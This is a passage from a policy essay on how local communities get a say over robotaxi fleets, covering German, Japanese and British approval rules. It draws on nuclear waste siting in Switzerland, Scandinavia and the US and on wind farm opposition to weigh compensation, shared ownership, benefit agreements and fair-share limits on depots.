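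Germany added rules for driverless operation to its Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*) in 2021. Under section 1e, the Federal Motor Transport Authority must approve the vehicle, and an authority designated by state law must approve the fixed operating area where it will run. Section 1d defines this area as a specified stretch of public road space.

This arrangement separates approval of the car from approval of where it drives, as some American officials have suggested. Engineers at one national agency can test the software once, while a more local authority decides whether it suits a particular set of roads. A company needs new approval to expand beyond the approved area, so the area limits the fleet.

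The approving authority is the municipality in some parts of Germany but not in others. Section 1e doesn't list the municipality's agreement among the conditions for driverless operation. A city can refuse an area under this section only if its state has made a city office the approving authority. Berlin and Hamburg are states as well as cities, so their governments can keep the decision. Whether a Bavarian town can refuse depends on where Bavaria has assigned that power.

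A company that carries paying passengers also needs a license under Germany's Passenger Transport Act. Cities and counties often issue these licenses for taxis and hire cars, so some have a second way to influence a robotaxi service.

Approval of an operating area depends mainly on whether the vehicle can handle the roads safely and without disrupting traffic. This test works well for problems such as a difficult tram crossing or a narrow street outside a fire station. It is less suited to a complaint that one district already has most of the depots, because the cars may be able to drive safely on that district's streets.

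### What a Japanese mayor is asked

Japan's amended Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless operation since April 2023. The operator needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, a regional body that oversees the police. Under Article 75-13, the commission must find, among other things, that the service won't seriously obstruct other traffic and that it will improve the convenience or welfare of local residents.

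Before granting a permit, the commission must ask the mayor of each municipality on the route whether the service would benefit residents. It doesn't have to follow the mayor's answer, but a permit would be harder to justify if a mayor said residents would gain nothing.

The Japanese test comes closest to checking whether the people who live with a service benefit from it. A fleet that filled a town's streets only to carry travelers between two other towns might fail. But the article treats a municipality's residents as one group, so a mayor could truthfully report that a town would benefit even if a few households beside the charging lot would lose sleep.

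The first permit, in May 2023, was for a service in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui Prefecture. Small carts carried passengers at up to 12 kilometers an hour (about 7 mph) along two kilometers of a former railway line. The town had helped set up the company that ran the service, so its mayor had little reason to object. The case therefore doesn't show what a commission would do if a mayor opposed a large commercial fleet.

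### Three positions on the ladder

| | Who approves the service | Local government's part | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (rules for England) | DVSA, for the transport secretary | The taxi licensing authority must consent; the government consults affected traffic authorities | Veto for the licensing authority, consultation for a London borough |
| Germany | A federal agency for the vehicle, a state-designated authority for the area | Varies by state; section 1e doesn't require the municipality's agreement | Veto only where a city office is the approving authority |
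| Japan | The prefecture's public safety commission | The mayor gives an opinion on the benefit to residents | Consultation |

A British licensing authority has the strongest guaranteed position, but its veto applies to the whole service. TfL might dislike one feature and still hesitate to refuse, particularly if the government wanted the service to go ahead. A German city that approves its own operating area can set the boundary to avoid a problem, while a Japanese mayor has to persuade the commission to do so.

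### Burdens inside the approved area

None of these approval rules requires anyone to check how a fleet's traffic, noise and waiting cars are spread between neighborhoods. The British Act requires permit holders to publish reports on their services, particularly on passenger safety and how they meet the needs of older and disabled passengers, but these subjects mostly concern people inside the car.

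TfL's own policy has the same gap. TfL (2025) lists five outcomes that driverless services should support: safer roads, efficient and reliable roads, better access, cleaner air with lower carbon emissions, and security. A company could improve all five across London while putting its charging lots and most of its empty miles in two or three boroughs.

TfL can already look for this. It can consider parking, charging and empty driving when it decides whether to give consent, and the Act lets a permit require a company to share data with public authorities. The Assembly committee wants TfL to make companies monitor their empty miles. The figures would need to be broken down by street, or at least by borough, and compared with where residents take rides, because a citywide total would be of little use for judging fairness.

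The best time to ask residents is before the first formal application, while a company can still choose another lot. TfL is still drafting its guidance and could tell companies to show where their cars will wait and charge, and how many trips each site will add to nearby streets. It could then ask people near those sites what they think. In Santa Monica, the city's transit director learned about the depot only after neighbors had started to complain.

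## Nuclear waste and wind farms: what happens when communities are asked

No operator of a large robotaxi fleet has yet needed the consent of the people living beside a depot. Governments have asked towns to host buried nuclear waste for decades, and wind developers have dealt with organized neighbors on hundreds of projects. Their experience bears on whether any community will consent, whether money helps, and who can refuse.

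### A Swiss village and the offer of money

In 1993, Switzerland was considering the mountain village of Wolfenschiessen for a nuclear waste repository. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee had interviewers ask 305 residents of the area whether they would accept it, and 50.8 percent said yes. The interviewers then asked again, adding that the national parliament would pay each resident of the host community a yearly sum. Support fell to 24.6 percent. In a second survey, of 206 residents, support fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the economists' 1997 paper.

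The amount made no difference. When people refused, the interviewers offered more, up to about $8,700 a year, and almost nobody changed their mind.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the payment had displaced a sense of civic duty, an effect they call motivation crowding-out. Suppose a resident accepts the site when:

duty + payment ≥ expected harm

Offering residents money to accept a facility can make them less willing if it reduces their sense of duty by more than the money is worth. In ordinary economics, a payment can only help. Suppose a resident's sense of duty is worth 6 to her and she expects harm of 5. With no payment, she accepts. If an offer worth 2 makes the request feel like a sale and her sense of duty drops to 2, duty and payment together are worth 4, which is less than the expected harm, so she refuses.

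The survey asked everyone both questions in the same order, and no comparison group heard the second question without the money, so some of the drop may come from being asked again. People may also have taken the payment as a warning, since they could reasonably infer that a government offering thousands of dollars expects trouble. The economists doubted this because few respondents linked the size of the payment to the risk, but respondents may not have known why they changed their minds.

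The answers were also hypothetical. In 1994 the village's voters approved the repository, which came with an offer of yearly payments. Voters in the wider canton of Nidwalden rejected the project in 1995 and again in 2002.

Later experiments disagree about how payments affect support. *Do financial incentives increase the acceptance of power lines?* (Simora, Frondel and Vance, 2020) reports a large randomized experiment in Germany. Hypothetical payments to the host community had no effect on support for a new line, and payments to individuals may have lowered it. The researchers suggest both lost motivation and the warning effect as possible explanations.

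In contrast, Knauf's *Can't buy me acceptance?* found that the 811 Germans it studied were more willing to accept a wind project near their homes if it came with cheaper electricity or with payments to the municipality or for social purposes. *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022) found that incentives helped even with nuclear waste, by reducing the number of people who wanted nuclear power but not the repository. An American survey, *Public Preferences Related to Consent Based Siting of Radioactive Waste Management Facilities* (2013), found that substantial offers modestly increased support.

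Frey and Jegen (2000) reviewed the earlier research in *Motivation Crowding Theory* and called the evidence for crowding-out compelling. The effect is probably real, but the halving of support in Switzerland looks like an extreme case.

Crowding-out also requires a sense of duty that payment can displace. Swiss people may feel responsible for Swiss nuclear waste. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* reports that 84 percent of respondents in a recent poll for the country's waste agency agreed that it was only fair to store the waste in Switzerland. Few tenants feel a duty to help Waymo charge its cars, so payment is less likely to backfire at a robotaxi depot, though nobody seems to have tested this.

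### How Sweden and Finland found willing towns

In the early 1980s, residents in Sweden drove off engineers who had come to drill test holes for a nuclear waste site. *Lessons from Europe on radioactive waste governance*, a Dutch study of ten countries by the Rathenau Instituut, found that such top-down attempts often failed.

In 1992 Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, wrote to every municipality in the country asking for volunteers to be studied as a possible site for a repository. Two in the far north, Storuman and Malå, agreed to be studied, then held referendums and voted no. SKB left both. Its departure probably helped it elsewhere, because other towns could see that agreeing to a study did not commit them to a repository.

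SKB then concentrated on places that already had nuclear facilities. It drilled in Oskarshamn and Östhammar for several years and in 2009 chose Forsmark, the site of Östhammar's power plant. The council consented in 2020, 28 years after the letter, and work on the site began in January 2025. Swedish law lets the municipality refuse, although the national government can override a refusal in exceptional cases.

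Finland's 1987 nuclear law gives the municipality a veto with no such exception. The industry studied several sites for more than a decade. In 2000 the council of Eurajoki, which has reactors on the island of Olkiluoto, voted 20 to 7 to accept the repository.

In October 2026, the Finnish government licensed the repository to operate. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that it may take up to 6,500 metric tons of uranium in used fuel, in about 3,300 canisters. Posiva, the operator, has given no detailed schedule and can't start until the national safety regulator has inspected the site. The ministry first asked the regulator to give its opinion by the end of 2023, but didn't receive it until August 2026. A town has more reason to trust a safety finding from a regulator that is willing to delay the project.

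Both hosts had unusual reasons to agree. Many residents worked in the industry or knew people who did, and used fuel was already at the local plant, so refusing would not have removed it. Storuman and Malå had neither connection and refused. The Nordic cases show that a town with a real veto may still agree, but they are weak evidence that a town with no stake in an industry would. A district with bus garages and mechanics might be the nearest equivalent for a robotaxi depot.

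### Yucca Mountain and the states that volunteered

Under a 1982 law, the United States planned to compare several sites for a nuclear waste repository. In 1987 Congress dropped every candidate except Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plant. Nevada's governor used his right under the law to reject the site in 2002, and Congress overrode him within months, as the law allowed.

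Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) surveyed 1,001 Nevadans for *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*. Their willingness to accept the repository depended heavily on the risk they saw for future generations and on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run it safely. Offering tax rebates did not significantly reduce opposition. Congress had already singled out Nevada by then, so the survey can't show how residents would have answered an open invitation.

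President Obama canceled the project in 2010 (Salon, 2013), and a commission he appointed recommended looking for hosts that would consent. The country still has no permanent site for its about 95,000 metric tons of used fuel (Joule Post, *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026*, 2026). More than 70 reactor sites store it in the meantime (Conrad and Worsfold, *The U.S. Should Look Abroad for Nuclear Waste Solutions*, 2023), and nobody asked the communities there to keep it for decades.

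Under the current effort, five states agreed to take waste from around the country in exchange for jobs and federal help with nuclear energy, according to Associated Press' *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage* (2026). *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (Patel, 2026) reports that the Energy Department chose those three states at the start of December 2026 to begin drafting host agreements. *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (Erblat and Merzbach, 2026) describes them as possible hosts.

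A state's offer doesn't show that the people near the site agree, and a community may accept a site that its state opposes, so the law has to settle in advance whose answer counts. In the 1990s the Skull Valley Band of Goshute, a small Native American tribe in Utah, agreed to a private store for used fuel on its reservation. The state fought the plan for years, and the store never opened. Wolfenschiessen also agreed to a site but its canton refused, and Switzerland then took away the cantons' veto.

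### Who opposes wind farms

Nuclear repositories are too rare to show which kinds of communities reject local projects. Wind farms are a better test, and like a depot, a wind farm can disturb its neighbors with noise while most of the benefit goes elsewhere.

For *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America* (2023), Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues gathered nearly 36,000 news articles about wind projects from 2000 to 2016. Student coders searched them for protests, lawsuits, attempts to pass laws blocking projects, and hostile letters to the editor. A project counted as opposed only if at least three articles described opposition to it.

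By that measure, 17 percent of American projects (197 of 1,184) and 18 percent of Canadian ones (41 of 231) met opposition. The American rate rose from 13 percent in the years up to 2008 to 19 percent afterward. Protests were small, with a median of 23 people in the United States and 34 in Canada in articles that gave a number.

| Census areas around wind projects | No opposition | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
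| United States: White residents | 81% | 89% |
| United States: Hispanic residents | 13% | 6% |
| United States: median household income | $49,500 | $50,300 |
| Canada: White residents | 97% | 98% |
| Canada: median household income | $67,000 | $73,000 |

In the United States, communities that opposed wind projects differed from the others in race and ethnicity, but the $800 gap in income was too small to distinguish from chance. In Canada, there was a clear gap in income and almost no variation in race. The paper's summary that "wealthier, Whiter communities" oppose wind projects therefore combines one finding from each country.

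The researchers call this "energy privilege". In their view, a community that blocks a wind farm keeps a coal or gas plant running longer near someone poorer. That is plausible, but the study didn't link any blocked project to a particular plant. Inside Climate News' *Is Race a Major Factor Behind Opposition to Wind Farms?* found that experts disagree about how much the racial pattern means. Hispanic communities may have had less time and money to fight wind farms, or they may have wanted the lease payments. Only the first explanation is a reason to worry about vetoes, and the data can't distinguish between the two.

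Opposition also doesn't always stop a project. The main dataset leans toward projects that were close to completion. The researchers added 25 opposed projects from another source, 24 of which had been canceled. The canceled projects were in communities that were 95 percent White on average. This is the most direct evidence that the power to stop a project is unequal, though it comes from only about two dozen cases.

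Going to court was the most common tactic in the United States, where opponents used it against 68 percent of the projects they opposed. Lawsuits cost money, so poorer communities may be less able to use a legal right that every community has. Taking away local power doesn't end opposition. Ontario removed local opponents' ability to block wind farms, but 37 percent of its projects still met opposition, about twice the Canadian average. The province was also building quickly, which may explain some of the difference.

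### The district that cannot refuse

Research on waste sites has shown that burdens can be unequal when nobody has a veto. If some communities have more power to veto a facility than others, the inequality can get worse, because the facility may be moved instead of improved. Suppose a fleet needs overnight space for 200 cars in a city with two districts, Hillside and Riverside. Each district's residents take half the rides. Each district has one suitable lot with 30 households beside it, and every 50 cars parked there wake each household once a night.

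| Who can refuse | Cars at Hillside / Riverside | Wake-ups a night at Hillside / Riverside | Yearly payment to Riverside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither, and the company splits the fleet | 100 / 100 | 60 / 60 | None |
| Only Hillside, which is richer | 0 / 200 | 0 / 120 | None |
| Both, and the company pays for consent | 0 / 200 | 0 / 120 | $300,000 |

The citywide total stays at 120 wake-ups after Hillside refuses, but Riverside's households now wake four times a night instead of twice, which is probably more than twice as bad. The veto would appear to have worked if the city looked only at Hillside.

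Giving Riverside the same veto only partly solves the problem. Suppose Hillside would want $900,000 a year to accept the cars, while Riverside, which needs the money more, would settle for $300,000. The company pays Riverside, and the cars end up in the same place. Riverside is better off than when it had no choice, and it may have judged its own interests well. But where the cars go still depends on who is poorer. If the district has 20,000 residents, the payment comes to $15 a year each, even though the cars wake only 30 households.

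Under Britain's consent rule, one authority holds the veto for all of London. This prevents such a contest between districts, but the same lopsided result is still possible.

### Compensation the host chooses

One remedy is to let the host decide what it wants in return. Before Eurajoki's vote, Posiva agreed to rent and restore an old manor in the town and to lend the municipality money for a new home for the elderly. Sweden's two finalist towns negotiated together, and in 2009, before SKB announced its choice, the industry promised them investments worth up to 2 billion kronor. Three-quarters would go to the town that did not get the repository. This split made the payment hard to see as a bribe for saying yes, and it meant the town that lost would still get something after years of cooperation.

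Negotiating compensation does not guarantee that a town will agree to host a facility. Massachusetts passed a law in 1980 under which hazardous waste companies bargained with host towns over compensation, with an arbitrator to settle disputes. The law never led to a facility. Most towns did not want one for any compensation a company would offer, and many did not trust the process.

For a robotaxi depot, the most useful compensation may be something that reduces the harm itself. A company could pay for soundproof windows, as airports do, or for a wall and a new gate. The people who should choose among these options are easy to identify when the harm is confined to a few buildings, but much harder to identify along a route. A city with the power to tax the fleet could instead pay each district according to the empty miles driven there, so the payments would shift if the company changed its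 routes. At 15 cents a mile, the rate in the Washington, D.C., bill, 10,000 empty miles a day would bring a district about $550,000 a year.

### Shared ownership

Some wind farms share profits with local people, beyond the usual rent to landowners. In the study by Stokes and colleagues, these projects made up 28 percent of the unopposed American projects and 19 percent of the opposed ones, which means that about 12 percent of them faced opposition, compared with 18 percent of the rest. The researchers take this as a sign that sharing profits reduces opposition. It may, but a community that already likes wind power is also more likely to invest in it.

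A wind turbine stays near the residents who own it, but a robotaxi may serve five districts in a day, so no local group is the obvious owner of the car. Local ownership could work for the lot where the cars park. A neighborhood trust or the city could own the land and rent it to the fleet, with quiet hours in the lease. If the company broke those terms, the landlord could enforce them without proving a public nuisance, and could decline to renew the lease. But the rent would also give the landlord a reason to tolerate more noise than the renters living nearest would like, so those renters would need seats on its board.

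### Benefit agreements

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises local groups benefits such as jobs or parks, and the groups agree to support the project or at least not to fight it. In 2001, a Los Angeles coalition won promises of local hiring, affordable housing, park money and residents-only parking from the developer of a sports and entertainment district beside the Staples Center.

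The weak point of these agreements is who signs them and who checks that the developer complies. At Atlantic Yards, an arena and housing project in Brooklyn, some of the groups that signed the 2005 agreement received money from the developer, and the developer never hired the independent monitor it had promised. Little systematic evidence exists on how often developers keep such promises, partly because the contracts differ so much.

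These agreements may suit robotaxis in states that bar cities from regulating them, because a company that signs a contract with residents accepts limits voluntarily. It could agree to screens, servicing hours and a maximum number of cars at a depot, and put up money that it would lose if it broke the terms. But where the company already has its permit and the zoning allows the depot, residents may have only the threat of bad publicity to bargain with. If the company moves to another lot, the contract also lapses in practice, and residents there have to negotiate their own.

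### Fair-share limits

None of these remedies prevents the Riverside problem, since a poor district can accept one facility after another. A fair-share rule addresses it directly by requiring officials to consider what each district already has. New York City added one to its charter in 1989. City agencies must consider how evenly they spread facilities such as shelters and garages, but they may still choose a district that already has many if they explain why. The rule has had limited effect.

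In 2018, the city council passed a firmer version. It cut the amount of trash that private waste stations were allowed to accept, by half in north Brooklyn and by a third in the South Bronx and southeast Queens. These stations handled most of the city's trash, and trucks ran past homes there day and night. The next year, the city opened a waste station on the wealthy Upper East Side after residents had fought it for more than a decade. To enforce a fair-share rule, a city sometimes has to overrule a neighborhood that wants to refuse. In the invented city, a limit of 100 cars in each district would protect Riverside, but if Hillside kept its veto, the company would have room for only half its fleet.

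Some people would rather choose sites by lottery. Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey (1997), in *Fairness and competence in democratic decisions*, studied lotteries for placing nuclear waste and found them acceptable only among sites that were already efficient choices. A city could place depots the same way by ruling out lots with bad entrances or bedrooms next to the chargers, then drawing at random from the rest.

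Fair-share limits are probably easier to apply to a fleet than to a waste station, because a company can move its waiting cars overnight. A city or state with authority over the fleet could cap each district's share of the fleet's waiting time and adjust the cap every few months. It would have to measure waiting time in small areas, or a company could meet the limit for Riverside while parking all its Riverside cars on one street. It would also need the location data that companies now treat as confidential.
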